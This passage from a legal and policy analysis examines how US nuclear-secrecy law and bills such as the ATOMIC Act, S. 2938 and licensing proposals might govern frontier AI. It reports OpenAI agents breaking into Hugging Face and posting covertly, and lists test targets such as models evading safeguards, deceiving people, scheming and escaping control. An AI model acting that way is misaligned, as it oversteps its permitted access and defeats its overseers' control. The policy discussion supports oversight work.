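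When a model outputs a secret, the developer's criminal liability still depends on intent or on "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States. Developers do not read most of what their models write, but Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability for two reasons. Judge Warren seems to have inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the information, without looking closely at what its editors thought. AI companies have also warned publicly that their models may become dangerous in this way. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to real risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

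The Institute for Law and AI is more doubtful. Its paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* warns that the government might struggle to establish in advance that a laboratory had reason to believe its model would be used to harm the country. That seems the better reading for a model nobody has tested. The editors of *The Progressive* had read Morland's article and heard the government's objections, while a company that issues a general warning about nuclear risk knows much less about what its model will produce. Warren's approach would fit fairly well if officials showed the company an output containing restricted data and it kept the model on sale.

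The way a company releases its model also matters. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can filter the answers, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that only an offending output might then be born secret. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the filters, and the weights might count as restricted data from the moment training encoded the information in them. The developer could then own a file that it had no right to possess and could not recognise as secret. Checking would require someone who knows the real weapons designs, and few AI companies employ many such people.

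Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure for testing. The largest laboratories can speak to officials privately, but smaller developers need to know whom to ask. The tests would cover both open models that may contain nuclear information and AI systems that could reconstruct it by using other tools for research. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also subpoena a developer if they suspected a leak.

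The Atomic Energy Act could also limit how states regulate AI. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have made developers of large models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass deaths from nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson think the federal Act may already occupy the field of nuclear information and so displace state rules on it. They note that the Act has no savings clause, a provision that would preserve state law. Their argument does not extend to biological weapons or cyberattacks, which the Act doesn't regulate, so it would leave most of a law like SB 1047 intact.

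They end by doubting whether secrecy is the right tool if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct what the government has classified. Phillips had drawn a similar lesson from his own bomb design, which he wanted to persuade the government to guard its plutonium better.

### How far the present Act stretches

LawAI describes how an official could try to turn the nuclear secrecy rules into a general licensing system for frontier AI without waiting for Congress. The Energy Department would issue a regulation stating that models that fail certain safety criteria are likely to be capable of producing restricted data. Anyone who wanted to create or distribute such a model would then need a permit under the department's existing rules on access to restricted data, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer who went ahead without one.

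LawAI considers this "somewhat unlikely". It ranks eleven existing powers by their likely usefulness for overseeing AI and places the Atomic Energy Act seventh, behind the Defense Production Act, export controls and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. Besides the difficulty over "reason to believe", LawAI's lawyers expect a First Amendment challenge, because a permit requirement could amount to a prior restraint.

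The Supreme Court has made it riskier to stretch the Atomic Energy Act to cover AI. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject a rule that would have pushed power companies from coal towards other sources of energy. Requiring permits across the whole AI industry under a statute about nuclear secrets would be at least as large a step.

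The plan would also fail to cover much of what worries people about AI. A model could be excellent at breaking into computer networks without containing any secret information about nuclear weapons. The Energy Department could not honestly call such a model a likely source of restricted data, and a new training method would be even further outside the Act.

### The ATOMIC Act

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2026, would address testing, a narrower subject than its name suggests. It would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program in the Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, sponsored the bill with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

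The proposed ATOMIC Act would have staff at the national laboratories test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade their own safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. The programme would last seven years, with a first report to Congress within a year and annual updates after that (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). It would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. These developers would have to give the testers secure access and technical information, and the government would have to protect their trade secrets. Deseret News reports that very large training runs could also bring a company under the bill, which sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 training operations.

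The bill borrows the term "restricted data" from atomic energy law. Its list of "AI nuclear incidents" includes the generation of such data, along with the loss of control of nuclear weapons or facilities and scheming by an AI system about them. Models would therefore be tested by people who know enough to recognise a nuclear secret, which most developers do not. After a bad result, the company could no longer say that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

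The sponsors do not present the programme as a way to control the industry. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the programme is research and is "not putting guardrails on it". Lawmakers would discuss limits later. The companies would keep their models, and AI research unrelated to nuclear weapons would remain public.

Caprio also argued that tests of the largest models would in effect cover smaller ones, because many smaller developers train their models on the answers of larger ones. This is only partly convincing, because a copy may have the original's knowledge without its safeguards, and if its developer publishes the weights, users can remove any filter. Zhang and Henderson worry most about such models, and a $2 billion threshold could exclude many of the developers who make them.

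### Is AI research speech?

Mark and Scher question whether Congress could legally classify AI research. Their doubts carry some weight because both work for organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and they call research classification a sound policy.

Mark and Scher write that no agency can now classify private AI research, and that under the major questions doctrine Congress would have to grant that power clearly. The Defense Production Act does not grant it, because Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for defence, and nothing in it makes a discovery secret. Congress would also have to decide how the agency could revise its definitions. Under the ordinary procedure, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before publication, the public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. These steps alone can take seven or eight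 months, which is a long time in AI. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive or shorten them, and note that rules on military and foreign affairs are already exempt from the comment period.

A court reviewing a secrecy statute would ask whether it restricts speech. A statute that makes academic research secret almost certainly does, because courts have long protected academic freedom. Research inside a company is probably speech too, although a court might give it less protection.

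The law on software is less settled. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that this restricted his speech. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sided with him on source code, which people write and read, but did not extend that protection to object code, which only a machine can use. The government changed its approach before the Supreme Court could hear the case, so the ruling is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also treated encryption source code as a way for people to exchange ideas, but added that judges should consider what the code can do.

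In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech. It still upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, because the law behind the order was aimed at what the program did.

Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Weights resemble object code because they only instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to explain anything to a colleague. LawAI also finds the case for restricting weights stronger than the case for restricting other code.

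Research is harder to control by law than models are, even though a research paper may do less immediate damage than a stolen set of weights. A law restricting the release of weights could treat them as part of a machine rather than as speech, whereas a law classifying training methods would apply to papers, lectures and conversations.

### The rule against prior restraint

If the research is speech, how the government restricts it matters. Mark and Scher distinguish a secrecy label from its enforcement. In 1971 the New York Times obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study of the Vietnam War. The label did not stop the newspaper from printing it, so the government had to ask a court for an order. Similarly, a statute could declare an AI method secret, but if its discoverer refused to cooperate, officials would have to go to court or prosecute.

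An order that stops publication is a classic prior restraint. The Supreme Court held in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that preventing such restraints was the chief purpose of press freedom, and it has presumed them unconstitutional ever since. The government lost the Pentagon Papers case, in which Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The whole Court did not adopt those words, but later judges and lawyers, including Warren and Mark and Scher, have used them as the test.

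Mark and Scher doubt that AI research could often meet the standard for a prior restraint. When Warren ruled in 1979, everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. In September 2025 they wrote that AI had produced no comparable demonstration, and that no court had accepted a speculative danger, even one to the survival of humanity, as grounds for a prior restraint. The government now has better evidence. It could cite Mythos, for example, to show that a model can find and exploit serious software flaws. But to stop a paper, it would have to connect the harm to that paper, and evidence about a finished model would only partly establish that connection.

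Prosecution after publication avoids the rule on prior restraint, but a law that punishes papers on one subject still restricts speech because of its content, so a court would ask whether it served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. A public trial can also expose further secrets. Mark and Scher observe that the government rarely prosecutes leaks of restricted data, and that it often prefers other laws when it does. In 2008 it accused Ben-Ami Kadish of passing about 150 documents to Israel, including restricted data on nuclear weapons, and charged him with espionage instead of a violation of the Atomic Energy Act. There is therefore little case law to show whether courts would uphold the Act's own penalties against a scientist who published openly.

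### The government's best reply

The government would first cite Judge Warren's decision to stop Morland's article, even though much of it was public and no reader could have built a bomb from it without a national industry. By his reasoning, a judge may accept a longer and less certain path from publication to harm if the possible harm is large enough. The government would also have a strong argument that the damage is irreparable, because nobody can recall a paper once laboratories around the world have downloaded it.

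The government would then argue that an AI method is closer to a tool than to an opinion. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software because of what it does, as in *Corley*. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors, although he argued that code is speech. In 2015 a Texas court refused to block federal restrictions on files for 3D-printed guns.

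*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the most useful precedent for the claim that courts should not wait for a catastrophe. A charity wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two groups the government had designated as terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help and did not require proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use the case mainly to defend limits on the release of dangerous models, since a released model could likewise strengthen people who mean harm. The government would surely cite it to defend limits on research too.

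This reply would give the government a fair chance of restricting weights, some chance of restricting a program that is ready to run, and a poor chance of defending a general ban on publishing research. *Holder* concerned help that the charity would have given directly to designated groups, and the Court left people free to speak independently, so a scientist who publishes for the whole world is in a different position. The cases on functional code concern code that performs a task when someone runs it, whereas an engineer who reads a paper must still decide to write the code.

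Congress could improve those odds with a narrow law that lists particular methods instead of whole subjects, records the evidence that each is dangerous, and requires officials to go before a judge within days and carry the burden of proof. Such a law would be easier to defend than section 10, but it would no longer make much research secret from birth, because officials cannot list a method before somebody has thought of it.

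Officials have carefully avoided this conflict in their export rules. LawAI explains that the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain unpublished software abroad, usually without a serious First Amendment problem. The department's rules generally exempt anything the owner has published. An AI version of section 10 would remove that exemption where it matters most.

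### A worked example: one paper on cheaper training

Suppose Congress copies section 10 as closely as it can. The law makes secret "all data concerning" the design and training of frontier models, the production of their weights, and the use of those models to develop better ones, except data that a commission has released. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A graduate student then finds a training method that reaches the same performance with 60 per cent less compute. She has tested it on a small model trained with 10^21 operations, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and she wants to publish.

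Read narrowly, the definition covers only data about models above the threshold, and her model is far below it. But her method would let a company that now needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model train an equally good one with 0.8 × 10^26, which is also below the threshold. The narrow reading would therefore exempt the discovery that most undermines the threshold. To close that gap, Congress would have to cover any method useful for training frontier models, whatever the size of the experiment. The statute would then apply to a large part of computer science, including work on chips, data and statistics by researchers who were not thinking about frontier models.

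Under that wider definition, her result is born secret. The law binds her, her supervisor, her co-authors, anyone who passes on the draft, and a company engineer who independently finds the same method.

Under penalties like those in the 1946 Act, a researcher would face up to ten years in prison if she published data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or give an advantage to any foreign nation, and up to twenty years if she intended such an advantage. In nuclear research, the "reason to believe" condition protected a good deal of harmless work from prosecution. It would protect very little AI research, because a method that cuts everyone's training costs by 60 per cent obviously helps foreign laboratories, including those of allies.

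If a researcher had never thought about foreign laboratories, that would be a defence unless a court decided that she should have known about the danger. The commission could close this loophole by sending her a letter explaining it. If she went ahead after reading the letter, she would find it hard to claim ignorance.

The commission would probably ask a judge to stop the paper before it appeared, and her lawyers would have their best chance at that stage. They would first attack the words "all data concerning", which cover far more speech than any danger could justify. They would then argue that the paper could lead to a disaster only if someone with a large data centre adopted her method and spent months training a model with it, the model proved dangerous, and someone misused it or lost control of it. The harm might well be irreparable, but it would hardly be direct or immediate. The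 judge would also ask why the government could not allow the paper and step in later, by controlling the chips or restricting the finished model.

The government would answer that Morland's article also could not have hurt anyone without a whole country's industry. But Judge Warren knew which weapon the article might help build, while the judge in the researcher's case would have only a forecast. Under existing cases she would probably win, at least against a statute this broad. She would have a harder time defending the release of a program along with the paper, and harder still if she added the weights of a powerful model.

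Even if the government won, its order might not keep the method secret for long. Another student or a foreign laboratory might discover the method and publish it, which would make the order as useless as the one against The Progressive. Independent discovery is more likely in AI than in weapons design, because a person can test many ideas on a rented computer without hard-to-get materials such as plutonium.

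The same statute would also cover a method for making models safer, since that is data about training. The commission could release the method, but until it did, outside scientists could not check it. Daniel Kokotajlo raises a related objection in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thinks that hiding the work of AGI projects makes it more likely that people will lose control of an AI system or that a small group will gain too much power through one.

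If the government mainly wants to protect the leading laboratories' methods, an easier option is to pay for the work and require secrecy in the contract. Those companies already keep much of their research as trade secrets. Researchers would accept the rules before they saw anything secret, and courts have been willing to enforce such agreements. This approach would suit a national project like the one Aschenbrenner predicted, but it would not bind the graduate student, who has signed no contract and learned nothing from the government.

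## The Senate bills that ask for nationalization options, 2025 and 2026

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would require the Energy Department to test the strongest AI models and develop options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill would order a study of nationalization but would not itself nationalize anything. Unlike some other bills, it would not have the government license AI developers or acquire shares in them.

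The sponsors presented the bill as a testing measure. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a press release from Hawley's office, Hawley promised "common-sense testing and oversight" and Blumenthal cited threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned nationalization in his statement.

### What developers would have to do

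Section 4 applies to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an "advanced artificial intelligence system". These developers would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needs, including the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training and architecture. A developer that refused could not deploy the system. "Deploy" covers any access outside the developer's custody, including free downloads and paid services. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day.

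The bill requires developers to cooperate with testing, but no model has to pass a test. If the testers found that a model could shut down a power grid, the department would send its developer a formal report on the risks, but the bill gives it no power to block the release. Jennings's later plan, which requires experts to approve a model first, is much stricter. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, nonetheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because of its compulsory disclosure and fines, and expects active regulation to follow. That prediction is reasonable because the bill also calls for the department to plan a permanent system of oversight.

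The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, published a favourable analysis of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The analysis does, however, criticize the bill for not requiring companies to disclose anything before they start training a model or use one internally. The bill may reach a little further than that, because it counts a person who takes "steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, and the duty to supply information does not depend on deployment. The department could therefore probably demand the weights of a finished model that a company used only in-house. But it would have to know about the model first, and the bill does not require companies to announce new models.

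The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. Its testers would try to get around a model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and estimate how likely "adverse AI incidents" are. Such incidents include loss of human control, use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. They also include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Testers could hardly measure such erosion in a laboratory, because it depends on how employers, governments and competitors use the model. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

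### How large a model the bill covers

An advanced system is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in the ATOMIC Act. Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule: multiply the model's parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights, by the tokens in its training data, which are words or pieces of words, and then by six. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the sum is

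6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the threshold. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about a month to train it.

A large model can fall outside the bill. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that used a tenth of its parameters per token would need 170 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

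The threshold would be hard to change. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. The AEC, by contrast, could add materials to its monopoly on its own authority. A more efficient training method like the graduate student's could make the threshold obsolete while Congress debated. The sponsors foresaw this problem and required the department's plan to account for more efficient training, but the plan is only advisory.

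The minimum fine adds up to $365 million a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion by the end of 2025, so the fine would have been less than 2 per cent of it. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it would be about 0.7 per cent. A large developer might accept that cost to keep its weights from the federal government, though it would be openly breaking the law and the bill sets no maximum fine. A small firm or a university that released an open model would face the same minimum, which could ruin it within a few weeks.

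### What the bill asks about nationalization

The last of the programme's eight tasks in Section 5 is to develop government oversight options, such as nationalization, for "preventing or managing" superintelligence "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". This wording could require the department to prepare the options now, in case superintelligence becomes likely, or allow it to wait until then. The bill does not assign anyone to decide when superintelligence has become likely.

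The bill's definition of superintelligence is also fairly broad. A system qualifies if it can work alone for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Aschenbrenner would use the term AGI for a system that only matched people, so the clause could apply sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

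Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with updates at least once a year. If the programme started on day 90, the first plan would draw on at most nine months of testing. The plan must include recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, an outline for automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, advice on whether the work needs a new office or agency, and options for "scenarios of imminent concern". The list of required contents does not include nationalization, so a secretary who opposed it could recommend a licensing system like that of the 1954 Act and discuss public ownership only briefly.

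In its analysis, MIRI welcomes the clause as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously. The clause does at least make nationalization something officials could study openly. But S. 2938 would let private companies keep operating while Congress gets a report and then decides whether to restrict them. This reverses the order of 1946, when Congress took ownership first and required a report before private firms could enter a new field.

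| Question | What S. 2938 would do | What a nationalization law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology? | Companies keep their models and data centres; the department can demand copies of the weights | Public title to the weights, the data centres or whole companies |
| Who may build or run it? | Anyone may train a model; developers that refuse to cooperate may not deploy one | A ban on private training above some threshold, and operators for the state's facilities |
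| What is secret? | The government's tests; research remains open | Rules on what the new public laboratories may publish |
| Who decides? | The energy secretary runs the programme; Congress decides what follows | A permanent body to control the models |
| What are the present owners paid? | Nothing, because they keep their property | A price, and a way to settle disputes over it |

Companies might still claim compensation for what they had to hand over. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but it found no taking where a pesticide maker submitted data to sell its product and knew how the government might use the data. An AI company that supplied its weights to deploy a model would probably be in the same position.

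### What Blackburn's draft carries over

On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of a much larger bill that included the same testing programme. Its full title, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, forms the acronym TRUMP AMERICA. The draft also covers children's safety, copyright, political bias in AI and developer liability. Blackburn became a cosponsor of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill the same week, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

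The section-by-section summary from Senator Blackburn's office confirms that Title VI of the draft contains the programme, the duty to take part and supply information, and the ban on deployment for developers that do not comply. The wording is also close to that of the original bill. *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control*, a hostile article in The New American, quotes sections 602 and 603, which keep the 90-day deadline, the list of materials that developers must provide, and the sentence that bans deployment. The article gives the fine as up to $1 million a day. If that is accurate, Blackburn turned the original minimum into a maximum, and a company could withhold its weights for at most $365 million a year in fines.

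The study of nationalization also survived, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). Neither the summary from Blackburn's office nor the press release that accompanied the draft, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses the word "nationalization" when describing Title VI.

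Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, backed an outline that Blackburn published in December 2025, according to *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By April 2026, her office listed more than twenty supporters in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026). They included the Motion Picture Association, the Recording Industry Association of America, the Authors Guild and several family groups, as well as organisations concerned with AI risk, such as Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Most of their statements concern copyright or children. A few praise model testing, but none mentions nationalization, so the list does not show support for public ownership.

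The White House was also less supportive of the draft than its title suggests. Blackburn, who was running for governor, had been working with the White House on the text, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). But two days after she released it, the administration published its own framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

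### Two testing centres and no budget

In April 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond's organisation, opposed Blackburn's plan to have the Energy Department test models, partly because the Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models with their developers' consent. Blackburn's draft would establish it permanently in law but also create a second evaluator at Energy. The Foundation considers CAISI better suited to the testing because it already works with the leading developers and the national laboratories.

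Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Network, supports both parts of the draft. He wants the Energy Department to test for strategic risks and CAISI to continue its work on standards. That division makes some sense because the Energy Department employs people who can recognise a nuclear secret. But companies would need to know which body made the final decision on a test, and two sets of testers would compete for the same few experts.

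Congress could avoid the duplication by giving compulsory powers to CAISI, but the Foundation would oppose that too. It wants testing to remain voluntary and calls the present arrangement a "healthy equilibrium". That description no longer fit by June, when the Commerce Department imposed its export limits on Anthropic. In August Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained that the government's treatment of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Under a statute, companies would at least know what they had to hand over, and Congress would have some say in how the tests worked.

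The Foundation's stronger objection is that the programme is an unfunded mandate, because the draft provides no new money for it. Coyle makes the same point about S. 2938. Congress often creates a programme in one law and funds it in another, but under either text the department would have only 90 days to get skilled testers, secure computers and enough chips to run the largest models in existence. It could borrow staff and machines from the national laboratories, but that would take them away from other work.

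### Could the Energy Department protect the weights?

The Foundation's main security objection is that the government would become another place to steal weights from. A company may spend billions of dollars on a model whose weights fit on a thumb drive, and anyone who stole them could run the model without paying for the research.

The Foundation notes that hackers got into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In 2020 Russian intelligence used the SolarWinds breach, an attack through widely used network software, to enter business networks at the department and at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in those weapons.

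These incidents are a good reason for caution, but they do not prove that the department would lose a model. The count of 159 does not measure how serious the intrusions were, and business networks are separate from the classified systems where the department could store weights. The Foundation also concedes that AI companies' own security sometimes falls short.

Still, a second copy of the weights adds risk, however carefully the department guards it. Suppose the company and the department each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent, nearly double the company's risk alone. If the department stored several companies' weights together, one break-in could expose them all. The extra copy makes theft less likely only if the department also helps the companies improve their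 own security, which S. 2938 does not require.

The bill also has few safeguards. It calls for classified testing but sets no standard for storing weights, and does not require the department to delete or return them when a test or the programme ends. Coyle points out that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing what it receives, whether by choice or under the Freedom of Information Act. Other laws partly fill that gap. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, and federal employees who disclose them without authority commit a crime, but neither law would prevent espionage.

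Testers have reasons to want more than ordinary access. With the weights, they can retrain a model to remove its refusals and find out what a thief could do with it, and they can examine its internal workings for signs of deception. But they could do this on isolated computers at the company's own site. S. 2938 would permit that arrangement, since the secretary may request weights but does not have to, and Congress could require it. Requiring it would address most of the Foundation's security objection, but not its objection to compulsion. The ATOMIC Act already comes closer to such a requirement because it requires secure access and the protection of trade secrets.

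### The sponsors' case for compulsion

The sponsors' best argument is that a company that volunteers for an audit can also limit it. On September 9, 2026, Blumenthal wrote to Altman about OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had given two outside auditors, METR and Redwood, data on only one week of the operation. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts that the agents had left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. Blumenthal concluded that the country needed "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", which he said his bill would require.

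S. 2938 would have helped with part of this. The department could have demanded the missing records if the model was above the threshold and the programme needed them, and OpenAI would have faced a daily fine for refusing. But the bill defines adverse incidents without requiring companies to report them, so the department might have learned of the operation no sooner than the public did. The department also has to arrange independent audits only "to the extent feasible", a weaker requirement than Blumenthal described. A duty to report serious incidents within a few days would have addressed the problem in his letter more directly than a copy of the weights.

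This evidence supports giving someone outside the company the power to see its records. It doesn't support nationalization in particular, because a regulator could have that power while the company stayed private. The sponsors have argued for the testing programme at length but have said very little in public about why the government might need to own a model.

### Where the two texts stand in December 2026

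Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

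Semafor reported that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was preparing a separate bill on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described talks on a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. These efforts hurt S. 2938's prospects, because the bill has been in Cruz's committee since Hawley introduced it.

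S. 2938 appears to be still in committee in December 2026. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists the referral as the latest action. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Blackburn's text appears to have remained a discussion draft.

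## Calls for a federal licensing commission, 2025 to 2026

A licensing law makes an activity illegal until the government permits it. S. 2938 does not do this, because a developer that cooperates with the testers may deploy its model regardless of what they find. Other proposals would require a company to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model, but would leave the company privately owned. Their usual precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses privately owned reactors under the 1954 Act. Altman had earlier suggested an NRC for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

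### Three proposals

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, make the historical case in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They begin in December 1953, when President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the Soviet Union had ended the American atomic monopoly. Congress was then rewriting the 1946 Act so that companies could enter the industry under a single federal regulator. They think the United States is in a similar position today, with a powerful rival and a disruptive technology. They credit the 1954 framework with keeping America ahead in both civilian and military nuclear technology. They see regulation as a way to outcompete rivals, and they want "a centralized, clear regulatory environment" that encourages commercial development.

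The 1954 Act made it illegal to build or run a reactor without federal permission, and for decades a utility needed a construction permit first and an operating licence later. A close copy of the Act for AI would require one permission before training and another before release. Mark and Scher treat the NRC as one of three models for approving AI, along with the agencies for medicines and aircraft. They would carry over its requirement for built-in accident prevention, which for AI could mean keeping a model off the internet and preventing anyone from copying its weights. A reactor stays on one site and changes slowly, whereas a company keeps adjusting a model after release and outsiders build products on it, so Congress would have to decide which changes need a new licence.

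In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent AI agency like the NRC. He had explained the idea that spring in an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, also naming the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as models. He said "We can't have a voluntary regime" and wants safety standards, strict fines and an agency stronger than the Commerce Department's testing centre.

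Khanna's three model agencies do different jobs. The NRC decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. The FAA approves the design of an aircraft and, separately, the production of copies. FERC mainly regulates how companies transmit and sell wholesale electricity between states. Except for hydroelectric dams, it does not decide whether a power station is safe to build. An AI agency could also set standards and impose fines without licensing anything, so Khanna's list leaves open whether a company would need permission at all. He named no bill and, when asked about legislation, said Democrats would first have to win back both houses of Congress. In August he wrote to the commerce secretary about the testing centre's lack of a permanent head, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm* (2026).

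The most detailed plan comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the Commerce Department's testing body into an independent agency with three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for any model above 10^25 operations. The applicant would have to submit a plan for managing risks, including a way to shut the model down.
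- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. The developer would declare its purpose and sector, and approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed.

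The thresholds are low. The training threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would cross it in about three days. About 250 such chips would require a compute licence, though a data centre of that size would need more than three years to reach the training threshold alone. The compute licence would therefore cover many universities and small cloud companies that could not train a frontier model. That makes sense if the aim is to stop a developer from avoiding the rules by renting capacity in many places, but the agency would have to oversee far more licensees than there are frontier developers.

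ControlAI would also ban some capabilities, even in models below the thresholds. No model would be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its designated environment, or improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, the last ban would stop a company from using one model to help write the training code for the next, a common practice in the industry. Another ban, through a drafting mistake, forbids developing a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which permits the systems it presumably means to prohibit.

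Under ControlAI's proposal, Senate-confirmed commissioners with staggered terms would run the agency, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. ControlAI takes this structure from the Securities and Exchange Commission. A separate AI Security Board of experts would define the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. ControlAI does not say who would appoint the board or whether the commissioners could overrule it. It also does not set a deadline for deciding an application or provide for an appeal.

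### Control without a statute

While these proposals waited for Congress, the Trump administration began to oversee releases itself. On June 2, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to measure the hacking ability of AI models with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The public launch might come later still.

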